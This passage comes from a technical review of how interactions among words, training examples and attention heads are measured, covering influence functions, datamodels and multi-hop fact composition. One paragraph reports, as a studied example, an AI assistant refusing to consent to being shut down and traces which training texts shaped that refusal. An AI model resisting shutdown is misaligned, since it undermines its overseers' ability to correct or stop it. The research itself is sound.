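The four studies should count as much less than four independent confirmations because their authors are closely connected. Qin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues share four authors, all at Tongji University. The other two studies share a corresponding author, Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who also co-wrote Li and Zhang. Wen Shen, a corresponding author of both Tongji papers, worked with Zhang on the sparsity proof by Ren and colleagues. In the study by Lou and colleagues, one author also lists an affiliation with SymTrustAI, a company that offers AI diagnosis.

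The Tongji studies mask words with a special token, while the other two use an embedding meant to carry no information. This difference makes it less likely that one mask explains all the results, but a weakness in the Möbius calculation would affect all four studies.

The studies also differ on fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that it first makes interactions sparser and then adds many new ones, while Wang and colleagues found that it makes them sparser by much less than distillation does. The two results may be compatible, because one study started from chat models and tracked a list of large interactions, while the other started from pretrained models and measured the whole distribution at the end of training.

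Together, the studies best support the finding that interactions among a few words change less between prompts, models and stages of training than interactions among many words. It is less clear that training teaches models to combine words in simpler ways. Training might instead make a model's output less erratic when words are missing, which would reduce noise in the scores for interactions among many words and make the remaining interactions look simpler and more consistent. Repeating the comparisons with Banzhaf interactions, which are less sensitive to noise for small sets, would help show which explanation is right.

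## How do language models combine patterns from separate training examples?

A model's answer can depend on several training examples jointly, but a correct answer alone doesn't show that it does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" in the earlier Dallas example, it may have combined facts from different documents, or a single document may have mentioned both cities. Pretraining datasets are so large that researchers can rarely rule out a single source by searching.

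Researchers study this question in three ways. They fine-tune a model on examples that each give a clue to something none of them states, they teach it two facts separately and ask a question that needs both, or they take a model's answer and estimate which pretraining documents contributed to it. In the fine-tuning experiments, the model usually has to answer immediately, because if it could write out its reasoning, it could recall the facts one at a time and combine them in its own text.

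### Shared patterns and synergies

Training examples can contribute to the same answer because they all provide the same information, or because they are informative only together. We can tell these cases apart with a value function f(S), the model's output after training on the set of examples S.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time, and each training example is one flip. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 8/7, and every tail multiplies them by 2/3. For an ideal learner, the flips' effects on the log-odds add, so it can learn a shared pattern from even a thousand flips without any interaction between them. Examples that all state the same fact outright are more likely to be redundant.

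Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are each 0 or 1. One example states that X₁ + X₂ + X₃ is odd, and another that X₁ + X₃ is odd. Together they imply that X₂ is 0, but either one alone leaves both values of X₂ equally likely. If f is the probability of the correct value, the interaction is 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. This is a pure synergy, since neither example changes f without the other.

In many tasks, each example helps on its own, but two together help more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a hidden city is one of three candidates, and two clues each exclude a different wrong one. The probability of guessing the right city is 1/3 with no clues, 1/2 with either clue and 1 with both, so the interaction is 1 - 1/2 - 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3. Most of the following experiments don't retrain a model on different subsets of the examples, so we have to judge from the structure of each task whether success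 requires a synergy.

### Inferring what no example states

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes five tasks in which GPT-3.5 had to infer hidden information from scattered examples. In one task, the training data gave distances and directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337", which was Paris. The task had five hidden cities, with 5,045 examples for each. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so no example gave away the location by naming a close neighbour. The researchers added noise to the distances so they would not exactly match figures from pretraining.

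| Task | Training examples | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | distances and directions from hidden cities | named the correct city 56% of the time |
| Coins | single flips of biased coins | probabilities identified the coin, with bias 0.7 or 0.8, in 22 of 24 fine-tuned models |
| Functions | single inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | defined most of the simple functions in Python |
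| Mixture of functions | input-output pairs from two unnamed functions | poor, but better than the control |
| Parity learning | whether sums of hidden 0/1 variables are odd or even | gave the correct value 80% probability |

The usual control measured how often the model gave the same answer to a question about a different hidden item. A model that answered "Paris" for every hidden city would have scored as well on the control as on the real test.

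The coin task gives the clearest evidence against a single memorised source. Distinguishing a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model must have accumulated information from many examples. Parity learning is better evidence of synergy, because coin flips all teach the same pattern, while one formula with several unknown variables is not enough to determine any of them.

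Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 examples in GPT-3.5's prompt. The model did worse this way than after fine-tuning on every task, and essentially failed at Locations, Coins and Parity learning. They conclude that fine-tuned models probably learn the hidden values during training, rather than recalling memorised examples when they answer. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which they compared the two.

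Many examples probably update the same internal feature. GPT-3.5 can already estimate distances from Paris. If fine-tuning makes its representation of "City 50337" more like that of Paris, this one change improves its predictions on thousands of examples and lets it answer questions about the country and its food. Treutlein and colleagues could not test this explanation because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give access to the model's internals. The mixture task shows that a shared name isn't essential, since its examples never label the functions.

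*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) finds that a model can recall some facts without being able to generalise from them. One of its tests trains a model to associate Paris with "crab" and checks whether it gives the same answer for Munich. The best predictor of generalisation, ahead of recall, is how easily a linear formula can read the fact from the model's activations before fine-tuning. This fits the idea of shared features, because an update along a direction that several items share can change the answers for all of them.

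The hidden information in these tasks is simple, and models performed worse when it was more complex. GPT-3.5 struggled with functions that both multiply and add. It beat the control by only 6% when composing two learned functions, compared with 20% when adding or subtracting them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines a different combination, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to make inferences about later examples. The paper suggests that this may explain why models learn more from sources that have proved reliable. If so, a statement and the evidence about its source affect the model jointly.

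### Two facts learned separately

Two-step questions test synergy more directly. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. They created 693 such pairs of facts and wrote 30 versions of each question. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, so the models had examples of the task. They used the other 243 pairs for testing.

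Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and could generally combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, all four performed at chance, and the two open models gave the correct answers about the same low probability as answers to other test questions. The test requires a pure synergy, because neither fact helps answer the question without the other.

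Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document. But this is weak evidence that it combined them because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing from a document that mentions both.

The best evidence that language models can combine separately learned facts comes from tests that pair a new fact with one the model already knows. In one study, researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, then asked who had created that language. Across 17 datasets, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and answered about 65% of questions about the real facts. It answered about 20% of the two-step questions, less than a third of the rate expected if it could always combine the facts it knew. Some names may hint at the answer. For example, the study gives Finland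 as the country of birth of "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen", and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. But such hints can't explain correct answers about her favourite programming language.

### Storing facts where a later step can use them

A transformer has to retrieve the first fact early enough for later layers to use it. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this by freezing some layers of OLMo-7b, an open model, during fine-tuning. In one dataset, the new fact was needed for the first step, such as using "John Doe lives in Tokyo" to infer which language people in his city speak. In the other, it was needed for the second step, such as using "John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo" to infer who is mayor of the city that contains a certain temple.

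The table shows the average rank of the correct answer among the possible answers. A rank of 0 means the model gave the correct answer the highest probability.

| Frozen layers | New fact as first step | New fact as second step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| first 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| all (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

Every fine-tuned version of the model recalled the new facts perfectly, so the model can store a fact in either early or late layers, but the location determines which questions the fact can help answer. The ranks look much better than the 20% accuracy in the experiments by Balesni and colleagues, partly because ranking an answer above a few alternatives is easier than producing it.

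Storing two facts in the right layers isn't enough for a model to combine them. Balesni and colleagues trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, and Llama 3 8B still performed close to chance. They suspect a mismatch in how the model represents the linking entity. Learning "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce the word "Hay", but looking up Hay's birthplace requires the representation the model has when it reads "Hay". *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also questions whether models always carry out the steps in layer order.

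*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides causal evidence for the mismatch. In one example, a person's citizenship changes to Japan. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model can name the new country but often fails to name its head of state. Shi replaced the activations at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" this person with the original model's activations for "Japan" in a neutral sentence. On 213 such questions, this raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting activations for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy in any of the three models tested. The second step therefore still works when it receives the right input.

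Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the phrase's activations towards those for the new entity. On the benchmark that mixes invented and real facts, this raised accuracy from 17% to 49% for Llama 3 8B and from 11% to 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. The upper limit was the models' accuracy when the question named the real entity directly, which was 67% for Llama and 66% for Qwen.

These results show that how a model stores a fact affects whether it can use that fact in a later step. They don't explain how ordinary training would produce the right form, because Shi's method specifies the desired activations directly. Shi also didn't test chains in which both facts are invented, where models do worst. The method relies on an existing representation of the linking entity, which an invented person such as Hay wouldn't have before training.

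*Dynamic Weight Grafting* moves selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original and finds two routes for recalling a new fact. The model can add the information while it processes the entity's name, or retrieve it at the final token just before answering. These routes can be redundant, when either is enough, or synergistic, when the model needs both. If a fact is available only at the final token, the model may retrieve it too late to use it in a second reasoning step. According to research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later layers often fail to use the entity that links the two facts, even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

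### The order and variety of examples

Feng and colleagues also studied how models learn to use stored facts. They assigned an animal to each city and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe "dax" Tokyo and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. They trained models on both kinds of statement for one group of people, then on only the "dax" statements for a second group, and tested whether the models could predict the second group's "wug" statements.

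The models did much better when the first phase began with the "dax" statements or mixed the two kinds together than when it began with the "wug" statements, although they learned the training statements in all three cases. The proposed explanation is that a model that has already learned where John Doe belongs can use that fact to learn the "wug" statement, whereas a model that hasn't must memorise the statement separately.

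To test whether training on "wug" statements creates a reusable procedure, the researchers added the weight changes from that stage to a copy of OLMo-7b that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals that matched the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. The rank was 8.38 when the weight changes came from a control model that had learned the "wug" statements without first learning the "dax" ones. The transferred weight changes therefore contained a way to get from a city to its animal, though they also carried over some memorised answers.

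This task differs from the one in which the model failed to combine two invented facts, so the results need not conflict. Here only the first fact was new, because the new people belonged to the same cities as the earlier group and the model had already learned in training to use the link from Tokyo to the tiger as a second step. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, both facts in each test chain were new, and the model had never used either one in a two-step question.

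The effect of order also makes an interaction between training examples harder to define. A value function f(S) gives each set of examples one output, but here the same set produced different models depending on the order of the examples. A researcher would need to fix the order or average over several orders before calculating an interaction.

Varied descriptions of a fact can enable a model to answer questions about it when repetition does not. In *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), models memorised biographies with over 99% accuracy during pretraining. They were then fine-tuned on questions about half of the people and tested on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero, even when pretraining had covered each person 1,350 times. When the pretraining data described the same facts in more varied ways, the models could answer questions about the people left out of fine-tuning.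 The two parts of the training data therefore interacted, because the value of the question-and-answer examples depended on how varied the biographies were.

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical account of this kind of generalisation. A model can retrieve stored facts that fine-tuning didn't revisit if fine-tuning covered enough of the relation patterns through which the model learned them. If it covered too few, the model may fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. The proof applies only to one-layer transformers under certain regularity conditions, so it doesn't show how much coverage a large model needs.

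### Tracing answers to pretraining documents

Fine-tuning experiments use small, artificial datasets. To study ordinary pretraining, researchers use influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how adding or removing a training example would change an output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence on a typical output came from many training sequences, which suggests that the models were not just reciting a few memorised texts.

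Larger models also drew on training examples that were related more abstractly. In one conversation, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 training sequences that most influenced the refusal shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and another influential one described a man struggling to survive in the desert.

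The same study found a limit on generalisation. A training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. However, GPT-3.5 could invert the functions it had learned in *Connecting the Dots*, even though it was trained only on inputs followed by outputs. It may have learned rules for inverting simple arithmetic functions during pretraining, but there is no such rule for reversing an arbitrary link between two names.

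In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare reasoning with factual recall. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on answers from two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions involving arithmetic, slopes or linear equations.

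For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Documents ranked below the top 500 contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so a lack of answers in the data does not fully explain the low figures.

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type. This pattern was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked mathematical but required no reasoning. For the slope questions, documents that explained the calculation or implemented it in code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the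 models learn general procedures from many documents and apply them to new numbers.

The procedural explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. The researchers consider this unlikely because the most influential documents were clearly relevant. Similar formatting also caused some of the correlation between questions.

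It's less certain that influence functions measure what they are supposed to. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the weak link between changes in a model's parameters and changes in its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues found in a separate check that removing influential documents from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data reduced its accuracy more than removing the same number at random. This supports their use of influence functions but doesn't directly validate the results for pretraining.

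Influence scores are marginal attributions, meaning each document gets its own score, so even accurate scores would not show that documents work only in combination. The correlations between mathematical questions show that the same documents help with many of them, which is evidence of a shared pattern. Grosse and colleagues also expect influence functions to miss nonlinear changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, where synergies may be especially important.

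Changing the training data is a more direct way to test whether models learn reusable procedures. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on abstract data generated by algorithms, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The first stage improved later training in several domains. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that particular kinds of procedural data improved particular algorithmic skills. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these gains, because the abstract data contains no ordinary facts or text to recall.

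An improvement after training on two datasets could come from their separate effects. Showing a synergy would also require results for a model trained on neither dataset and for models trained on each one alone.

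## How are interactions between training examples measured?

The most direct way to find out what a group of training examples contributes is to retrain the model without it. If D is the full training set and f(S) is the output after training on S, removing a group R changes the output by f(D without R) - f(D). The interaction between two examples i and j is then

f(D) - f(D without i) - f(D without j) + f(D without both)

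This is the discrete derivative of the pair, with all the other training examples as the context.

Near-duplicates show why the interaction matters. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is also its prediction. Two identical training examples have the answer 1, and each adds (1 - θ)²/2 to the training loss. A penalty of θ²/2 pulls θ towards zero. The test example also has the answer 1.

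| Copies kept | θ after training | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2/3 | 0.056 |
| one | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| neither | 0 | 0.500 |

Removing one copy raises the test loss by 0.069, from 0.056 to 0.125, but removing both raises it by 0.444, to 0.5. The interaction is 0.056 - 0.125 - 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.306, more than four times the effect of removing either copy alone.

Measuring the interaction between every pair of examples in a real dataset would take too long. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and about 1.25 billion pairs. A small, heavily optimised network can be trained on half of these images in 17 seconds on one A100 GPU. Even at that speed, one run per pair would take about 670 years. Each pair would also need several runs, because training involves randomness and the same data can produce noticeably different models.

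### A linear fit to many retrainings

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained many models on random subsets of the data and fitted a linear formula to the results:

f(S) ≈ w₀ + the sum of w_i over all the examples i in S

They call this formula a datamodel. For each test image, they used the LASSO to fit a separate datamodel that predicts the correct class's margin over the strongest wrong class. They fit all the datamodels using the same set of trained models. For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data, which takes about a week on a machine with eight A100s.

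A datamodel is additive, so the predicted effect of removing a group of training examples depends only on the sum of their weights. On new random halves of the training set, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues also removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, including the training images most similar to the test image. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for a dataset of satellite images.

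These results count against interactions dominating, but they don't show that interactions are small. The 0.99 correlation pools thousands of test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier to classify than others, though plots for individual images also show a clear linear trend. Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every prediction would not change it.

A linear fit can correctly predict the effect of removing a group even when its members interact strongly. In the example above, a copy lowers the test loss by 0.375 when the other copy is absent and by 0.069 when it is present. The fit averages these two effects and gives each copy a weight of -0.222. The two weights together correctly predict that removing both copies raises the loss by 0.444, but each weight overstates the effect of removing only one copy by a factor of three.

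The effect of removing a larger group of duplicates is harder to predict. With ten copies, the weights from random halves of the data predict that removing all ten would raise the loss by 0.08, but the true increase is 0.50. The prediction is too low because a random half nearly always contains several copies, so each one seems to add little. With random tenths of the data, a copy is often alone, and the same calculation gives 1.8, which is far too high. This fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that weights from each subset size predict the effects of some kinds of removal better than others.

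The weights are still useful for finding influential groups. For about half of 300 test images, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that removing 250 or fewer chosen training images would make newly trained models misclassify the test image. Retraining confirmed the estimate in over 90% of cases.

### Estimating removals without retraining

Influence functions need only one trained model. Let θ now stand for all of its parameters and L(θ) for its loss on the test data, which serves as the value function. The estimate has two steps. In the first, removing example i shifts the parameters by approximately

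v_i = (1/N) H⁻¹ g_i

Here N is the number of training examples, and g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i. H is the Hessian of the training loss, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The shift is larger in directions where the loss is flatter, because the data constrain the parameters less there.

The second step approximates the change in test loss as ∇L·v_i, where ∇L is the gradient of the test loss. Both steps are linear approximations, so the estimated effect of removing a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. For the two copies, the estimates are 0.037 each and 0.074 together, a sixth of the true effect of removing both, 0.444.

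### A pairwise term from the curvature of the test loss

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the first step but make the second more accurate. They add the individual shifts to get v_R, the total shift for the group, then expand the test loss to second order:

L(θ + v_R) - L(θ) ≈ ∇L·v_R + ½ v_Rᵀ K v_R

K is the Hessian of the test loss. For a group of two examples, v_R = v_i + v_j, and multiplying out gives

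(∇L·v_i + ½ v_iᵀ K v_i) + (∇L·v_j + ½ v_jᵀ K v_j) + v_iᵀ K v_j

The brackets contain the separate effects, and the last term is the interaction. The paper calls the whole quadratic part the "interaction term", which also includes each example's effect on itself. Including these self-effects makes little difference in a group of 400 similar examples, because there are 79,800 pairs and only 400 self-effects.

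The pairwise term is positive when two examples shift the parameters in similar directions and the test loss curves upwards in those directions. Adding examples reverses both shifts, which changes the sign of the first-order term but leaves the pairwise term as it was. Its practical meaning depends on whether the examples help or harm the model:

- If two similar examples are helpful, removing both does more damage than the separate effects suggest, and adding both brings less benefit.
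- If two similar examples are harmful, removing both brings less benefit than the separate effects suggest, and adding both does more damage.

Because the value function here is a loss, a positive term counts as a synergy under the earlier definition, although Heo and colleagues call such examples redundant.

### Same label, different label

For logistic regression with two classes, the pairwise term has a simple form. If p is the predicted probability of class 1 and y is the true label, 0 or 1, then the interaction between examples a and b is proportional to

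(p_a - y_a)(p_b - y_b) × similarity of a and b

The similarity between the inputs takes the curvature of both losses into account. For example, suppose two similar inputs both have label 1, with predictions of 0.8 and 0.7. The errors are -0.2 and -0.3, and their product is +0.06. The examples are redundant, so adding both reduces the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. If the second example instead has label 0 and a prediction of 0.3, its error is +0.3 and the product is -0.06. The examples are then complementary, because together they help the model place the boundary between the classes.

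The formula also shows that examples the model already predicts confidently and correctly barely interact, because their errors are close to zero. Heo and colleagues extend the result to deep classifiers by replacing the inputs with the gradients of the logits. Two examples then count as similar if they affect the model's parameters in similar ways. For more than two classes, the rule about labels holds under extra conditions, including that the model's predictions favour the correct classes.

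### When the parameter shifts don't add

The pairwise term covers only one source of interaction. Heo and colleagues assume that the parameter shifts add. But after removing one near-duplicate, the remaining data constrain the parameters less, so removing the second shifts them further. In the example with two copies, removing the first lowers θ by 1/6, and removing the second lowers it by another 1/2.

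Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, had addressed this second source. They expand the parameter shift to second order and keep the straight-line approximation for the test loss. For a small group, the extra shift is approximately

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j H⁻¹ H_i v_j

where H_i is the Hessian of the loss on example i. Each term describes how removing i changes the shift caused by removing j. Heo and colleagues say that this method has no comparable pairwise structure, but Basu and colleagues explicitly separate out a pairwise part and use it to search for influential groups.

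| Estimated rise in test loss | Removing one copy | Removing both |
|---|---|---|
| First-order influence | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| Second order in the test loss | 0.043 | 0.099 |
| Second order in the parameters | 0.049 | 0.123 |
| Second order in both | 0.060 | 0.192 |
| Exact retraining | 0.069 | 0.444 |

When both copies are removed, all four estimates are much too low, because no other data constrain θ and the model changes drastically. Second-order methods should do better when a removal is large enough for examples to interact but too small to change the model that much.

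In tests by Basu and colleagues, their method worked better for a simple model than for a more complex one. For logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, it predicted the effects of removing large groups of training examples much better than first-order influence did. When they removed more than 36% of the data, the gain in correlation with retraining was almost always above 40%. For a small neural network, neither method's predictions had a statistically significant correlation with the results of retraining.

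### Comparisons with retraining

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with retraining for six combinations of dataset and model. They used logistic regression on handwritten digits, small neural networks on the digits, on clothing images and on two tables of numerical data, and ResNet-9, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they chose 50 groups of training examples for which the model gave similar outputs. Each group had 400 examples, or 100 for the smallest dataset. They retrained the model without each group and measured the change in average test loss.

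The interaction-aware estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, exceeding first-order influence by up to 0.67. First-order influence did well on the digits, but its correlation was close to zero on the harder combinations. The method of Basu and colleagues was unstable, and adding their correction to the interaction-aware estimate either made almost no difference or substantially reduced the correlation. A correction that is right in principle can therefore fail in a neural network, where the retrained parameters may not change smoothly as examples are given less weight.

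The improvement may be smaller in other settings. The researchers deliberately chose groups of similar examples, where additive estimates are known to fail. Using the average test loss may also favour a second-order method. Training brings the gradient of the average training loss close to zero, and if the test data are similar, the gradient of the average test loss will also be small, which makes the first-order term small. Repeating the test with random groups and with the loss on single test examples would show how far the advantage extends.

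### Choosing fine-tuning data without duplicates

When developers select training data by adding up individual scores, the selected set is repetitive because the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble each other. Heo and colleagues instead choose one example at a time. They score each candidate by combining its estimated separate effect with its pairwise terms for all the examples already chosen, which makes near-duplicates of earlier choices less likely to be chosen.

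With small networks and two image datasets, choosing training examples by first-order influence favored a few classes and did worse than choosing at random. The interaction-aware method selected examples from the classes about as evenly as random selection did and led to a lower test loss.

The researchers then selected fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B from about 270,000 instruction examples. They first fine-tuned the model on a random 5% of the pool and used this version to calculate the scores. For each of seven tasks, they selected another 5% and fine-tuned the original model on those examples. They compared their method with random selection, first-order influence, LESS (which compares gradient directions), and RDS+ and NV-Embed (which select text similar to the target task).

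| Task | Random | First-order | LESS | RDS+ | NV-Embed | Interaction-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 46.75 | 19.35 | 41.83 | 58.44 | 57.97 | 52.69 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 24.65 | 20.63 | 8.82 | 24.65 | 8.43 | 30.94 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.11 | 88.70 | 89.01 | 90.44 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.46 | 48.66 | 62.11 | 52.19 | 53.94 | 63.43 |
| PIQA (common sense) | 77.50 | 77.38 | 77.40 | 75.14 | 75.13 | 79.39 |
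| ECQA (common sense) | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.19 | 70.88 | 71.75 | 71.17 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.76 | 76.92 | 76.73 | 57.60 | 76.52 | 79.87 |

The interaction-aware method had the best score on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all of them. The comparison with first-order influence is the most informative because both methods used the same gradients and first round of fine-tuning. Adding the quadratic part raised the average score from 57.31 to 66.85 with almost no extra compute. The whole procedure took about 31 GPU-hours, including only 0.07 GPU-hours per task for the final selection step.

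This is good evidence that avoiding redundancy improves data selection, but weaker evidence that the estimated interactions are accurate. The comparison didn't include a method that combines first-order scores with a simple penalty for similar text, which might have brought much of the same benefit. The calculation also estimates the effect of adding examples to the data from the first round, whereas the final model trained only on the selected examples. The advantage over random selection varied too, from 0.4 points on ARC-Easy to 7 on HellaSwag.

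### Synergy and redundancy in CIFAR-10

Butler and colleagues looked for interactions between training examples by applying ProxySPEX, their method based on boosted trees, to a small image classifier. They reused the 300,000 CIFAR-10 models that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on random halves of the data. They fitted trees to these models' outputs for 60 test images, six from each class, and converted the results to Möbius coefficients.

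The strongest redundant interactions involved training images that looked very similar to each other and to the test image. The synergistic ones included images from different classes, which Butler and colleagues interpret as jointly shaping the decision boundary. This resembles the result for logistic regression, but the two studies define synergy differently. When at least one image in a set comes from a different class than the test image, Butler and colleagues call the interaction synergistic if it *lowers* the score of the correct class. A cat and a dog that together helped the model recognise another cat would count as redundant in their study and complementary in the logistic regression study.

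They acknowledge that their rule is only a heuristic. For one frog image, it misclassified redundant bird images as the top synergy because those images also took part in strong higher-order interactions.

The 300,000 retrainings were also few for so many units. By the formula for ProxySPEX budgets, they correspond to an α of about 0.38, compared with 2 to 8 in the experiments on prompts. A pair's Möbius coefficient describes models trained on at most those two images, but every model in the data was trained on 25,000, so the trees had to extrapolate very far. Butler and colleagues present the interactions as example images and don't report how well the interactions predict the outputs of new models.

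Banzhaf interactions would avoid the extrapolation, and the existing models could be used to check them directly. For any pair of images, about 75,000 of the 300,000 models were trained on both, and about as many on only the first, only the second, and neither. If ProxySPEX found a pair using some of the models, comparing the four groups' averages among the remaining models would test whether the interaction is real.

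### What this shows about language models

Repeated retraining is feasible when fine-tuning a small language model. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 different sets of 1,000 examples. They used the results to train AirRep, a model that predicts which sets will most reduce the loss on a given test example. AirRep scores how relevant each training example is to the test example, then takes an average that gives more weight to examples with strongly positive or negative scores.

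On new sets of examples from four datasets, AirRep's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the actual results, compared with 0.18 for the best gradient-based method and 0.20 for a version of AirRep without the weighting. Sun and colleagues say the weighting captures interactions within the group, and the prediction is indeed not a sum of separate effects. But AirRep never compares the training examples with each other. Two examples that are equally relevant to the test question receive the same weights whether they are duplicates or contain different facts. The improvement therefore doesn't show that AirRep can distinguish redundancy from synergy.

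None of these studies measured interactions between pretraining documents. Sun and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and the Llama-3.1-8B experiment selected data for a model that had already finished pretraining. Fitting a datamodel to pretraining would require thousands of complete pretraining runs, and Sun and colleagues consider datamodels usually impractical for large language models. First-order influence functions can be computed at that scale but miss interactions. Second-order influence functions could in principle be applied to pretraining data, but none of these studies checked second-order estimates against retraining for any language model.

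Researchers could feasibly run a smaller experiment, starting from a model partway through pretraining and comparing the effects of further training on two small groups of documents, on each group alone, and on neither. For example, each group could contain one of the facts needed to answer a two-step question. Repeating the four runs with several random seeds would give a good estimate of the interaction at that stage of training. Researchers can use this design to confirm a suspected interaction, but not to search billions of documents for unknown ones.

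## How are interactions between attention heads and internal features measured?

Researchers often measure an attention head's importance by removing it and seeing how much the output changes. This fails when another head can compensate for the removal. In the following invented example, head A normally supplies the correct answer, and head B supplies it only when A is missing. The value function is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the best wrong one.

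| Heads kept | Value |
|---|---|
| both | 3.0 |
| A only | 3.0 |
| B only | 2.8 |
| neither | 0 |

Removing A lowers the value by 0.2, and removing B changes nothing, so both heads look unimportant. Removing both lowers it from 3 to 0. The interaction is 3 - 3 - 2.8 + 0 = -2.8, a strong redundancy. The Shapley values would be 1.6 for A and 1.4 for B. A researcher using these scores would not discard both heads, but might wrongly conclude that B contributes nearly half the value in the intact model, when it contributes nothing there.

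### Backup heads and self-repair

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues, 2023) describes backup heads of this kind in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", mainly because a few heads attend to that name and copy it. When the researchers ablated these heads, others that normally contributed little copied the name instead.

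Compensation for a missing part is called self-repair, and it doesn't require a backup head. Because normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, removing one head's output usually scales up everything else in the stream. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) attribute part of the self-repair they observed to normalisation. They also found that the repair is usually incomplete and varies a good deal between prompts.

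Because of self-repair, ablating a head measures how well the model performs without it, which can differ from what the head contributes when the model is intact. Freezing the other heads during the ablation gives a closer estimate of that contribution. Whether the other heads were frozen made a large difference in the "Aunt Sally" experiment described earlier.

### Choosing which attention heads to keep

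Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to look for interactions between attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately, so each group had 96 heads and 4,560 possible pairs. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 high-school US history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each group, they measured accuracy with 5,000 random sets of heads switched on, which took about two and a half hours on one H100 GPU.

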